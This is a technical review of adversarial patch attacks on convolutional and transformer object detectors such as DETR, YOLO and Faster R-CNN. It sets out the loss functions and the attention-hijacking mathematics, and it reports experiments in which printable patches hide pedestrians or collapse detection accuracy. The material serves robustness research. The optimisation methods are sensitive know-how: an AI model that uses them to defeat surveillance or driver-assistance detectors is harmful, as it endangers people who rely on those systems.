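# Adversarial patches against transformer-based and convolutional object detectors

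## Convolutional and transformer detectors, and what a patch attack does

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name such as "person" or "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Surveillance cameras, driver-assistance systems and mobile robots use object detectors. An adversarial patch is a small image region whose pixels an attacker can set freely. The attacker optimises these pixels to make the detector err, for example by missing a person in plain view or reporting a car on an empty road. The attacker can paste the patch into a digital image, or print it and hold it up to a camera.

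For years almost all detectors were convolutional neural networks, which compute each feature from a small neighbourhood of the image and combine small features into larger ones over many layers. DETR (Detection Transformer) introduced a different family in 2020, in which any region of the image can exchange information with any other through attention, a learned form of weighted averaging. This family has since become fast enough for practical use. *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (2023) reported 53.1 AP (average precision, the standard accuracy score from 0 to 100) at 108 frames per second for a model called RT-DETR. Its descendant in *RT-DETRv4* (2025) reached 55.4 AP, compared with 53.4 for the convolution-based YOLOv13-L. Most research on patches, however, has been done on convolutional detectors, and its results may not carry over to transformers. Attention across the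 whole image might make a detector harder to fool, because it can draw on more context, or easier to fool, because a patch in one corner can influence a decision about an object in another.

### From image to boxes in a convolutional detector

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced the detector of the same name, which works in two stages. A backbone, a stack of convolutional layers already trained to classify images, turns the picture into a feature map, which is a coarse grid with one feature vector for roughly every 16 pixels in each direction. A small network then slides over this grid. Each position has nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. For each anchor, the network outputs the probability that the box contains an object of any kind and four corrections that shift and stretch the box. A 1000 by 600 pixel image has about 60 by 40 grid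 positions, which gives about 20,000 candidate boxes.

Many of these candidates cover the same object, which training makes almost inevitable. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. During training, every anchor with an IoU above 0.7 with a true box counts as correct, so the detector learns to respond to one object at several anchors. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) reduces this duplication by keeping the highest-scoring box, deleting all boxes that overlap it by more than a threshold, and repeating with the best remaining box. In Faster R-CNN, this leaves about 2,000 proposals. At test time, the best 300 or so go on to the second stage, which gathers the features inside each proposal, predicts its class and adjusts the box again.

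YOLO ("You Only Look Once") has no separate proposal stage. The original version (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, *You Only Look Once*, 2015) divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all. Each box has a confidence value, which should be zero where there is no object and should otherwise equal the IoU between the predicted and the true box. Multiplying this value by the cell's class probabilities gives the final score. NMS matters less than in Faster R-CNN, but it still adds 2 to 3 points of accuracy. Later versions predict far more boxes. According to the review *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), YOLOv3 uses three grids of 13, 26 and 52 cells a side with three boxes per cell, or 10,647 boxes for a 416 by 416 pixel image.

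The receptive field, the part of the image that can affect a given unit of the network, is the property most relevant to patches. For the two backbones that Ren and colleagues used, the proposal network has receptive fields of 171 and 228 pixels, on images whose shorter side is 600 pixels. Something at the right edge of the image therefore cannot change the proposal score for a pedestrian at the left edge. This is the usual reason for expecting a patch to work only on or near its target. But this limit does not apply to all convolutional detectors. Deeper backbones have larger receptive fields, and the original YOLO ends in two fully connected layers, so each of its 98 boxes depends on features from the entire image.

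### One image through DETR

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) treated detection as set prediction. The network outputs the final set of objects in one pass, without anchors or post-processing. Given an 800 by 1280 pixel photograph of a person, a bicycle and a dog, it should output those three objects.

The image first passes through an ordinary convolutional backbone, a ResNet-50, which shrinks it by a factor of 32 in each direction to a grid of 25 by 40 positions. A further layer reduces the feature vector at each position to 256 numbers, and DETR flattens the grid into a sequence of 1,000 tokens, each representing one region of the image. Attention by itself ignores order, so the model adds a position code to each token.

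The encoder then applies six layers of self-attention. Each layer updates every token with a weighted mixture of all 1,000 tokens, with weights that depend on how well the features of two tokens match. After a single layer, a token from the top left corner can contain information from the bottom right. When Carion and colleagues removed the encoder, accuracy fell by 3.9 points overall and by 6.0 points on large objects. In the trained model, the attention maps of the last encoder layer seem to separate individual objects.

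The decoder then takes in 100 object queries. Each is a learned vector, the same for every image, that ends as one predicted object or as nothing. *MDETR* (2021), which builds on DETR, describes the queries as slots for the model to fill. In each of six decoder layers, the queries exchange information through self-attention and then draw information from the image tokens through cross-attention. Carion and colleagues found that this cross-attention is fairly local, falling mostly on the extremities of an object, such as heads and legs. They suspect this is enough because the encoder has already separated the objects. Queries also come to specialise in different areas of the image and box sizes.

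Finally, a small network converts each query into a box and a class. The classes include "no object", and in the example 97 of the 100 queries should be classified that way. DETR therefore can't report more objects than it has queries.

Training forces the queries to share out the objects. For each training image the procedure pads the list of true objects with "no object" entries until it has $N = 100$ items $y_i$, and then searches for the one-to-one assignment $\sigma$ between these and the predictions $\hat{y}$ that has the lowest total cost:

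$$\hat{\sigma} = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{N} C\big(y_i, \hat{y}_{\sigma(i)}\big)$$

The cost $C$ is low when the prediction gives the true class a high probability and its box fits. The query matched to the dog is trained to predict the dog better, while a second query that had also put a box around the dog is trained to output "no object". Training therefore penalizes duplicates, whereas Faster R-CNN rewards them and deletes them later. *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) credits self-attention with learning to remove the duplicates, and an experiment by Carion and colleagues fits that account. They ran NMS on the output of each decoder layer. It helped after the first layer, where the queries could not yet compare their results, and slightly hurt after the last, where it deleted correct boxes.

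DETR was slow to train and weak on small objects, partly because the cost of comparing all tokens with each other grows with the square of their number. *Deformable DETR* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2020) replaces the full comparison with deformable attention. Each query has a reference point in the image and samples the feature map only at a few offsets from that point. The model predicts the offsets and the weight of each sample from the query's own features, without comparing the query with the features at the sampled points. By default, it samples four points for each of eight attention heads on each of four feature maps of different resolution, or 128 points per query, regardless of image size. In the encoder, the image tokens are the queries, and each uses its own position as its reference point. The offsets have no upper limit, so a query can in principle sample any part of the image,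 but within a single layer it receives no information from places it does not sample. The 300 object queries still use ordinary dense self-attention among themselves.

### Several designs under one name

The term "transformer detector" also covers detectors outside the DETR family that use a transformer as the backbone and leave the rest of the design unchanged. ViT (Vision Transformer) divides the image into squares and applies self-attention to them. Swin limits the self-attention to small windows, which it shifts from layer to layer so that information can spread. Either backbone can feed a conventional detection head that uses candidate boxes and NMS. The table sorts the common detectors by three design choices that can vary independently.

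| Detector | Backbone | Whole-image attention | Query decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | convolutional | none | no (anchors, NMS) |
| FCOS | convolutional | none | no (one box per grid position, NMS) |
| YOLOv5 | convolutional | none | no (anchors, NMS) |
| Swin or ViT with a conventional head | transformer | ViT: in some or all backbone layers; Swin: within windows only | no (candidate boxes, NMS) |
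| YOLOS | transformer (plain ViT) | dense, in the backbone | no separate decoder; learned detection tokens pass through the ViT beside the image tokens |
| DETR | convolutional | dense, in the encoder | yes |
| Deformable DETR | convolutional | sampled points, in the encoder | yes |
| DINO | convolutional or Swin | sampled points, in the encoder | yes |
| RT-DETR | convolutional | dense, on the coarsest feature map only | yes |

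Detectors with the same name can have different architectures. *DINO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports results for its detector with both a convolutional backbone (ResNet-50) and a large transformer backbone (Swin). Some recent YOLO models, though grouped with convolutional detectors, also contain attention layers.

If a patch fools YOLOv5 but fails on DETR, we cannot tell from that result alone which difference between the models protected DETR, because they differ in backbone, attention, decoder, use of NMS and training length. A Faster R-CNN with a Swin backbone has very little in common with DETR, although both are called transformer detectors, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the other. Models within the DETR family also differ. *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026) argues that their varied encoders produce inconsistent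 attention behaviour, which makes it harder for a patch made on one model to work on another.

The original DETR experiments provide the closest match between a transformer-based and a convolutional detector. With the same ResNet-50 backbone, about the same number of parameters (41 and 42 million) and long training for both, DETR and a strengthened Faster R-CNN each scored 42.0 AP on COCO, the standard collection of everyday photographs for this task. But Faster R-CNN did better on small objects, scoring 26.6 to DETR's 20.5, and DETR did better on large ones, scoring 61.1 to Faster R-CNN's 53.4. Distant pedestrians appear small, so if an attack were tested mostly on them, some of DETR's existing weakness on small objects could easily be mistaken for an effect of the patch.

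### What the attacker optimises

Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its true boxes and classes, and $f$ the detector. Write $A(x, P, L)$ for the image after pasting patch $P$, of height $h$ and width $w$, at location $L$. The attacker looks for

$$\hat{P} = \arg\max_{P \in [0,1]^{h \times w \times 3}} J\big(f(A(x, P, L)),\, y\big)$$

where $J$ is a loss that grows as the detector's output gets worse from its owner's point of view. The computation resembles ordinary training with the roles exchanged. The attacker pastes in a random patch, runs the detector, computes the loss, and follows its gradient back through the network to the pixels of the patch. The pixels change and the network's weights stay fixed. After some thousands of repetitions the patch is ready.

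The condition under the arg max restricts each colour value in the patch only to the range that an image can hold. An older kind of attack instead alters every pixel of the image by an amount too small to notice. A detector that withstands one kind of attack may not withstand the other. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) pointed out that an early patch attack, DPatch, never enforced the colour limit, so its patches did not correspond to real images.

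A well-known patch that people can actually print comes from Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. They wanted a square of cardboard, about 40 centimetres a side, that would hide whoever held it from YOLOv2, a fully convolutional detector. They ran YOLOv2 over photographs of pedestrians from the Inria dataset to find the people, pasted the current patch onto the middle of each person, and turned it by up to 20 degrees, rescaled it, added noise and varied its brightness and contrast, so that the result would survive a printer and a camera. Their loss, which they minimised, had three terms:

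$$\alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

Here $L_{nps}$ penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, $L_{tv}$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and $L_{obj}$ is the highest objectness score in the image. Objectness is YOLOv2's estimate that a box contains an object of any kind. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the three terms. Of two other versions, one lowers the score for the class "person" and the other lowers the product of that score and the objectness score.

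They then counted how many people YOLOv2 still found on the test images at a fixed confidence threshold. Without a patch the figure was 100% by construction, because the detector's own output served as the truth. A patch of random noise lowered it to 87.14% just by covering part of the body. The patch against the class score lowered it to 77.58%, the one against the product of class score and objectness to 39.31%, and the one against objectness alone to 26.46%. About 61 percentage points of the best patch's effect therefore come from its pattern rather than from covering the body. The class version may be weaker because lowering the "person" score tends to make the detector classify the person as something else. One of the patches that included the class score came to look like a teddy bear, both to people and to the detector. The evidence for the printed patch is thinner, consisting of video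 footage without counts in which the patch "seems to work quite well", though holding it in the right position mattered. The patches also transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

Four distinctions describe this attack and most others.

Its aim was suppression, which makes the detector miss real objects. The opposite is fabrication, which makes it report objects that are not there. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) calls these disappearance and creation attacks, and traces the first physical demonstrations of both to work on stop signs. The architecture affects how hard each is likely to be. To hide a person from Faster R-CNN or YOLO, the patch has to lower the scores of all the candidates that fit the person, since NMS will keep even a single survivor. In DETR, one query usually detects the object, but another could detect it if the first is suppressed.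 To fabricate an object, the attacker can target any of 10,647 candidates in YOLOv3, or any of 100 queries in DETR.

Thys and colleagues used an on-object patch, which lay on its target. A remote patch overlaps none of the objects it attacks. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* set out to build one when almost all physical attacks on detectors covered the object. An on-object patch always benefits from hiding part of its target, so a noise control like the one above is necessary. A remote patch lacks this advantage, so its success is better evidence that information has travelled across the image.

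The same pattern had to work for everyone in the dataset, so it was a universal patch, whereas a per-image patch has to work on only one picture. For a universal patch, the formula uses the average loss over many images, and usually over many locations and distortions too, instead of the loss on one image. *DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) averaged over images and random positions. Per-image patches are easier to find and show what is possible in the worst case, but a universal patch is closer to an object that someone could carry.

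Thys and colleagues computed their patch using the gradients of YOLOv2 itself, which makes theirs a white-box attack. Attacks on the attention mechanism often need the same access. In *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (2023), Alam, Alouani and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the part of the model that chooses the sampling points. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the patch on one model and tries it on another. Thys and colleagues tried this on Faster R-CNN with little success.

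### What mAP measures

Most studies report the damage as a fall in mean average precision (mAP). To compute average precision (AP) for one class, an evaluator sorts all predicted boxes of that class, across all test images, by confidence. A box counts as correct if its IoU with a true object reaches a threshold and no higher-ranked box has already been matched to that object. Going down the list, the evaluator tracks precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean of AP over classes.

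AP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5. Redmon and Farhadi (2018) were already calling it "the old .5 IOU mAP detection metric" in *YOLOv3*. The COCO score, often written AP or mAP, averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The DETR in the matched pair has an AP50 of 62.4 and a COCO score of 42.0. Because the COCO score includes stricter thresholds, a patch that only shifts boxes slightly can lower it and leave AP50 almost unchanged.

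Take a test set with four people in it, and sort the detector's boxes from most to least confident.

| Effect of the patch | Boxes (✓ correct, ✗ false) | People found | False boxes | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 4 | 0 | 100 |
| suppression | ✓ ✓ | 2 | 0 | 50 |
| fabrication, high confidence | ✗ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✗ ✓ | 4 | 4 | 50 |
| fabrication, low confidence | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | 4 | 4 | 100 |

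In the second row, precision is perfect, but the list ends when recall reaches one half. In the third row, half the boxes from the top of the list down to each correct box are false, so precision is one half at each person found. Both detectors score 50, although the first misses two pedestrians, whom a car could then hit, and the second would make a car brake for four who do not exist. In the last row, the false boxes rank below all the correct ones, so they do not lower the score.

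AP penalizes low-confidence extra boxes so little that adding them can raise DETR's score. When a query's most likely class was "no object", Carion and colleagues reported the second most likely class instead, with its corresponding confidence, and gained 2 points of AP. mAP alone therefore doesn't show what a patch did. Recall at a fixed threshold, which Thys and colleagues used, accounts for missed people but not false boxes, which need a separate count at the same threshold.

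## Mathematical analysis of how one patch can draw attention across the whole image

A convolutional layer and an attention layer both compute each new feature vector as a weighted sum of earlier ones. In a convolutional layer, training fixes the weights, so a patch can change what goes into the sum but not how much each part counts. In an attention layer, the weights depend on the image, so a patch can change them too. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, argued that under certain conditions a single token controlled by an attacker can draw nearly all the attention of almost every other token, however far away.

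### How one key can take most of the attention

For each token, an attention layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ by multiplying the token's features by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and the output for token $i$, are

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij} v_j$$

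where $n$ is the number of tokens and $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The number in the exponent is the logit. The softmax, which exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, makes the weights of each query add up to 1. DETR's cross-attention uses the same formula, except that the object queries supply the $q_i$ and the image tokens supply the keys and values.

DETR runs eight of these calculations, called heads, in parallel in every layer. Its feature vectors have 256 numbers, so $d_k = 256/8 = 32$. DETR adds the position codes before computing queries and keys, but not values, so how well two tokens match depends partly on their positions.

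The key $k_p$ of the token under the patch appears in the logits of all $n$ queries. If the attacker can shift this one vector so that it matches every query well, all $n$ outputs change at once.

To see how good the match must be, suppose that the patch's key has logit $z$ for some query and that all other keys have logit 0. The patch then gets the weight

$$a_p = \frac{e^z}{e^z + n - 1}$$

and it reaches 99% when $z = \ln(99(n-1))$. The DETR models that Lovisotto and colleagues studied have at least 625 tokens, or 2,500 in a variant with a finer feature map. The required logit is about 11.0 for 625 tokens and 12.4 for 2,500, so having four times as many competitors helps the detector very little.

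| Logit of the patch's key | Weight among 625 tokens | Weight among 2,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 8.0% | 2.1% |
| 8 | 82.7% | 54.4% |
| 11.0 | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| 12.4 | 99.7% | 99.0% |

When a query gives the patch token 99% of its attention, the output is $o_i = 0.99\,v_p + 0.01\,\bar{v}$, where $\bar{v}$ is the average value of the other 624 tokens. Each of those tokens contributes about 0.0016%, compared with 0.16% under uniform attention. Every such query receives almost the same vector from the head, whether its token lies on a bicycle or on the sky.

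The token keeps some of its own content, because DETR adds the old features to the attention output and then rescales the sum, but it loses its context. That loss alone need not ruin detection, since DETR loses only a few points of AP when trained without an encoder. However, the attack also adds the attacker's vector $v_p$ to every token, and the network's later layers were not trained on such inputs. The larger $v_p$ is, the less of the token's own content remains after rescaling.

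Equal logits are a fair description of DETR before training, when, as Zhu and colleagues point out, its attention is nearly uniform. After training, attention concentrates on a few places, and the patch has to outdo those as well. In general it needs

$$z_p \geq \ln 99 + \ln \sum_{j \neq p} e^{z_j}$$

If one other key among the 625 has a logit of 10, the patch needs a logit of about 14.6. Its logit must always exceed the largest other logit by at least 4.6.

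### When a small change to one token is enough

Any key can reach a high logit if the attacker may change it without limit. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore asked when a small change is enough, using an artificial attention layer whose inputs and weights they controlled. They drew random tokens whose features had mean $\mu$ and variance 1, and set $W_Q = -wI$ and $W_K = wI$, so each token's query is the token multiplied by $-w$ and its key is the token multiplied by $w$. The attacker could alter one token, moving each of its features by at most $\epsilon$. The attack succeeded if at least 95% of the queries gave that token's key a weight of 0.99 or more. When $\mu$ is positive, lowering every feature by $\epsilon$ is a strong attack because it moves the key in the direction of the average query.

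The smallest successful $\epsilon$ fell as the projection weights $w$ grew, as the dimension $d_k$ grew, and as the mean $\mu$ moved away from zero. A short calculation with the same layer explains all three effects. Lowering every feature of the attacked token by $\epsilon$ changes its logit for query $i$ by

$$\Delta z_i = \frac{w^2 \epsilon}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{c=1}^{d_k} x_{ic}$$

where $x_{ic}$ is feature $c$ of token $i$. Across the queries, this change has mean $w^2 \epsilon \mu \sqrt{d_k}$ and standard deviation $w^2 \epsilon$. With DETR's $d_k$ of 32, and $w$ and $\mu$ both equal to 1, lowering the features by 2 raises the logit by 11.3 on average, close to what the 625-token example required. Doubling $w$ makes that 45. If $\mu$ is 0, however, the average change is zero whatever the other settings. The key then moves closer to half of the queries and further from the other half.

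Lovisotto and colleagues explain the role of the mean geometrically. In each dimension, the average query lies at $-w\mu$ and the average key at $w\mu$, a gap of $2w\mu$, while queries and keys each have a spread of $w$. A larger $w$ stretches the gap and the spread equally, so only a larger $\mu$ separates the queries and keys into two distinct clusters. Once the clusters are far apart, all the queries lie in roughly the same direction from any key, and the attacker can move a key toward all of them at once.

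Trained models plausibly meet these conditions. The normalisation layers before attention can shift features away from a mean of zero, and many implementations add separate constants to the queries and keys, which has a similar effect. To assess the weights, Lovisotto and colleagues computed the largest singular value of $W_Q W_K^\top$, which is the greatest factor by which this product can stretch a vector. Training raised it from about 1.3 in all six layers of DETR's encoder to 7.9 in layer 1, 10.6 in layer 2, 15.4 in layer 3, and between 29 and 50 in the last three.

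In the artificial layer the same quantity equals $w^2$, so the trained values correspond to a $w$ between 2.8 and 7.1. This comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, though, because the artificial matrices stretch every direction equally, while the largest singular value describes only one direction. A change to the key in another direction is amplified less.

### Why ordinary gradient attacks tend to miss this route

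An attacker who follows the gradient of the detector's usual loss may never find this weakness. A change in the patch can affect an attention output in two ways, which the product rule separates:

$$\nabla o_i = \sum_j (\nabla a_{ij})\, v_j + \sum_j a_{ij}\, (\nabla v_j)$$

The left-hand sum is the effect through the weights and the right-hand sum is the effect through the content. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the ratio of the first to the second on 100 COCO images, leaving out the matrix $W_V$, which both share. The median for DETR's encoder was 0.21 in layer 1 and 0.035 in layer 2, then rose gradually to 0.15 in layer 6. In layer 2, the gradient through the content is therefore typically almost 30 times as large as the gradient through the weights. An attack that follows the total gradient mainly optimizes the content of the patch's token, as if the attention weights were nearly constant.

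The softmax causes this imbalance. The slope of the patch's weight with respect to its own logit is $a_p(1 - a_p)$. In the 625-token example, this slope is only 0.0016 at a logit of 0, and raising the logit to 1 increases the weight from 0.16% to just 0.43%. The slope peaks at 0.25 when the patch has half the attention, at a logit of about 6.4, and falls back to 0.01 at a logit of 11. At low logits, the attacker's gradient is therefore small and gives little indication of the large gain in attention at higher logits.

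Lovisotto and colleagues avoid the problem by computing a loss from the logits, before the softmax. In its simplest form, for one head, the attacker maximises

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{q_i \cdot k_p}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Each logit contributes to this average with the same slope, $1/n$, however small the patch's current share of attention.

Tests on image classifiers suggest that the choice of loss matters, though not equally for every model. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked ViT-B with a patch covering 0.5% of the image. Accuracy fell to 13.5% with the ordinary loss alone and to 5.0% when they added the loss on the logits. With momentum, which carries part of each optimisation step over into the next, accuracy fell to 3.1% with the ordinary loss and 0.1% with the combination, so a better optimiser can partly make up for the small gradients. On DeiT-B, adding the loss over all queries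 to the attack with momentum made it slightly weaker, leaving 19.3% accuracy instead of 16.8%.

*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly on a detector, DETR. The attack changes every pixel of the image by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, instead of adding a patch, to push the encoder's attention towards a chosen wrong pattern. The paper compares a loss on the logits with a loss on the weights after the softmax. When the target was equal attention to all tokens, the logit loss reduced mAP from 42.1 to 0.97, and the post-softmax loss reduced it to 7.96. When the target reversed the order of the logits, mAP fell to 1.28 and 7.45 respectively. These results support the small-gradient argument, but the softmax only weakens the signal, since attacks through it still reduced mAP to below 8.

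The equal-attention result also shows that spreading attention evenly can do as much damage as drawing it to a particular place, at least when the attacker can alter the whole image.

### Deformable attention has no shared key

In Deformable DETR, Zhu and colleagues replaced the formula above with

$$\text{DeformAttn}(z_q, p_q, x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} W_m \left[ \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{mqk}\, W'_m\, x(p_q + \Delta p_{mqk}) \right]$$

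Here $z_q$ is the feature vector of query $q$, $p_q$ is its reference point, $m$ indexes the heads and $k$ the sampling points, and $x(\cdot)$ is the feature map at the sampled location. $W_m$ and $W'_m$ are learned matrices. One linear layer computes the offsets $\Delta p_{mqk}$ and the weights $A_{mqk}$ from $z_q$ alone, outputting 64 coordinates and 32 logits per query for a single feature map.

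This formula contains no key vectors, so changing the features under the patch does not change the weight that any query gives to that location. The softmax covers only the points that a query samples, and all other locations get no weight. Alam and colleagues give two reasons why the attack on dot-product attention fails here: even the most frequently sampled location has queries that never sample it, and each query's sampling points depend on its own features, which leaves no common pattern to exploit.

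The attacker has to move the sampling points instead. For this, Alam and colleagues minimise a loss that is, in simplified notation,

$$\sum_{l,m} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{q,k} \left\lVert p_q + \Delta p_{lmqk} - t_k \right\rVert^2$$

where $l$ counts the layers, $N$ is the number of sampling points in a head and $t_k$ is the location to which the attacker wants point $k$ to move. A further term raises the logits of these points, again before the softmax. The task is much larger than moving one key. An 800 by 1280 pixel image gives Deformable DETR about 21,000 tokens over its four feature maps, and with 128 points each, a single encoder layer has some 2.7 million sampling points. The attacker does not need all of them, but no single vector controls them together.

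Distance also limits the attack, because redirecting a query requires changing that query's own features, and information from the patch must first reach it. That information can travel through the receptive field of the convolutional backbone, or over several layers if one token samples the patch and another then samples that token. Jayasundara and colleagues accordingly describe the attack by Alam and colleagues as redirecting the sampling points of nearby tokens. The dot-product attention among the object queries does not remove this limit, because the patch has no key there and can act only through what the object queries have read from the image.

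Deformable attention is still not robust in general. An attacker who can alter every pixel can directly influence the features of every query, and Jayasundara and colleagues reduced DINO, which uses deformable attention, from 56.8 to 1.44 mAP in this way. *PatchGuard* (2025), a paper on image anomaly detection, argues from a simplified attention layer that sparse attention is easier to attack than widely spread attention, because a smaller change to the input produces a chosen change in the output. This is compatible with the argument about the missing shared key, which concerns how far one patch's influence can spread rather than how large a change the attacker needs.

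### From one layer to a whole detector

The artificial layer lets the attacker set a token's features directly. A real attacker can only change pixels, which the backbone converts into features, so some of the most effective feature changes may be impossible to produce. The analysis also covers only one head in one layer, while DETR's encoder has 48 heads across six layers. It does not determine how many heads a patch must dominate before the detector misses objects.

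Real image tokens may also fall less neatly into two clusters than random ones do. *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* shows an example in which a patch trained to attract attention from the whole image changed the attention scores mainly near itself. The paper attributes this to object and background features differing too much for one patch to match both.

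A more general theorem is no better at predicting results. Jayasundara and colleagues cite a proof that dot-product self-attention is not globally Lipschitz, so no fixed number limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. They acknowledge that this describes the worst case and does not bound the effect of any particular perturbation.

The mathematics gives reason to expect that remote patches can work on DETR but will need a different method on Deformable DETR. It doesn't estimate the damage or compare it with what a patch on an object does to Faster R-CNN. The effect varies widely even among DETR models. Using patches of the same size and the same combined loss, Lovisotto and colleagues reduced a DETR with a ResNet-101 backbone to about 2 mAP, but one with the smaller ResNet-50 only to 21 mAP.

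## White-box experiments on DETR and Deformable DETR

The figures of 2 and 21 mAP come from an experiment in which Lovisotto and colleagues had full access to four pretrained versions of DETR and attacked them with a method they call Attention-Fool. Two versions have a ResNet-50 backbone and two have the deeper ResNet-101. One of each pair is the DC5 variant, which has a finer feature map and four times as many tokens.

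### Attention-Fool on DETR

Lovisotto and colleagues took 100 images from the COCO validation set and scaled them to 800 pixels on the shorter side. They pasted a square patch with sides of 48, 56 or 64 pixels into each image, centred 80 pixels from the left and top edges. The largest patch covers at most 0.64% of the image. They optimised a new patch for every image but kept the position fixed, so the attacker could not search for a favourable spot.

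The position is the centre of the token in the third column of the third row, since DETR without DC5 has one token for every 32 pixels in each direction. The attack tries to draw the other tokens' attention to this token.

The loss has two parts. The first is a classification loss whose target class is "background", DETR's "no object" class. It aims to suppress detections by pushing the object queries towards predicting no object. The second is the average attention logit from the previous section, computed for the target token in the first encoder layer only. The attack computes this average for each of the eight heads and uses the largest, which lets the optimiser concentrate on a single head. Lovisotto and colleagues chose the first layer because they suspected that DETR is especially brittle where the backbone's features enter the encoder, since the backbone produces large activations.

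The optimiser started from random colours and took 1,000 steps, four times as many as in the tests on classifiers. Before computing mAP, Lovisotto and colleagues removed every predicted or ground-truth box with more than half its area under the patch, so the score leaves out objects that the patch simply hid.

| mAP with a 64-pixel patch | R50 | DC5-R50 | R101 | DC5-R101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 53.00 | 54.25 | 54.41 | 56.74 |
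| Ordinary loss only | 34.91 | 17.67 | 31.76 | 34.71 |
| Ordinary and attention loss | 21.03 | 7.34 | 2.07 | 4.19 |
| Attention loss only | 29.52 | 15.03 | 2.05 | 10.18 |

A patch made with the ordinary loss lowers mAP by between a third and two thirds. Adding the attention loss lowers the R101 model's mAP from 31.76 to 2.07, and the model then misses nearly every object. The R50 model still scores 21.03, or 40% of its clean mAP.

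Patches trained with the attention loss alone, which ignores the detector's output, did more damage than ordinary patches on all four models. The advantage was less consistent for smaller patches. Across three patch sizes and four models, the attention loss alone beat the ordinary loss in nine of twelve cases. The clearest exception was a 48-pixel patch on DC5-R50, where the attention loss reduced mAP to 32.60 and the ordinary loss reduced it to 27.69. With both losses together, a 48-pixel patch, which has a little over half the area of a 64-pixel one, reduced mAP to 34.88 on R50, 18.94 on DC5-R50, 9.80 on R101 and 17.05 on DC5-R101.

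The DC5 variant has four times as many tokens as the plain model, but this gave no consistent protection. It was more vulnerable than the plain model when both used a ResNet-50 backbone, and slightly less vulnerable when both used a ResNet-101. This fits the earlier calculation that extra tokens barely raise the logit the patch needs.

The large gap between R50 and R101 has no established explanation. Lovisotto and colleagues observe that the larger models are more vulnerable to their attack, but they do not isolate a cause. The whole-image attack by Jayasundara and colleagues, which corrupts the encoder's attention by changing every pixel slightly, reduced both models to similarly low scores, 0.97 mAP for R50 and 0.93 for R101. If both encoders fail once their attention is corrupted, the difference under a patch probably comes from how far 64 pixels can shift one token's key through each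 backbone.

The choice of layer may also matter. When Jayasundara and colleagues attacked one encoder layer of DETR-R50 at a time, targeting the last layer worked best, leaving 0.97 mAP, compared with 3.60 for the first layer and 7.36 for the third. This result may not carry over to a corner patch, which can't alter every token directly and may need the later layers to spread its effect. But Lovisotto and colleagues compared layers only on classifiers, where the best layer varied by model, so the R50 model may have a better target than the first layer. A stronger attack could leave less than the 21.03 mAP that remained after this one.

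DETR-R50 scores about 42 on the full COCO validation set but 53.00 on these 100 images, so each result should be compared with the clean score in its own column. Jayasundara and colleagues list Attention-Fool's 21.0 in a table of attacks on a DETR-R50 with a clean score of 42.1, which makes the attack seem to halve the score when it actually removed 60% of it. Their table also shows only the least affected of the four models.

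The attention loss may also suit suppression better than other aims. It was very effective in the tests on classifiers when any wrong answer counted as success. When the attacker demanded one particular wrong class, it made almost no difference, raising the success rate on ViT-B from 42.7% to 43.1%. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that the two losses were poorly balanced in that test. Another possibility is that drawing attention to the patch mainly destroys information about the scene, which would be enough to hide objects but would not help the attacker choose what the model reports instead.

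### Restoring one token

A patch changes many tokens besides the one beneath its centre, because the convolutions in the backbone mix pixels over a wide area. Every token whose receptive field overlaps the patch changes to some degree, and the damage could in principle come from any of them. To find the source, Lovisotto and colleagues ran the clean and patched images through the backbone separately, then replaced the target token's patched feature vector with its clean one. All other tokens kept their patched values, and the encoder and decoder processed the mixture as usual.

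| mAP, 64-pixel patch | No patch | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, token restored | Both losses | Both losses, token restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 38.96 | 21.03 | 51.85 |
| DC5-R50 | 54.25 | 17.67 | 17.51 | 7.34 | 52.92 |
| R101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 33.35 | 2.07 | 48.85 |
| DC5-R101 | 56.74 | 34.71 | 35.67 | 4.19 | 56.61 |

On DC5-R50, restoring one token out of at least 2,500 raises mAP from 7.34 to 52.92, 1.3 points below the clean score. The same substitution barely changes the score when the patch is made with the ordinary loss.

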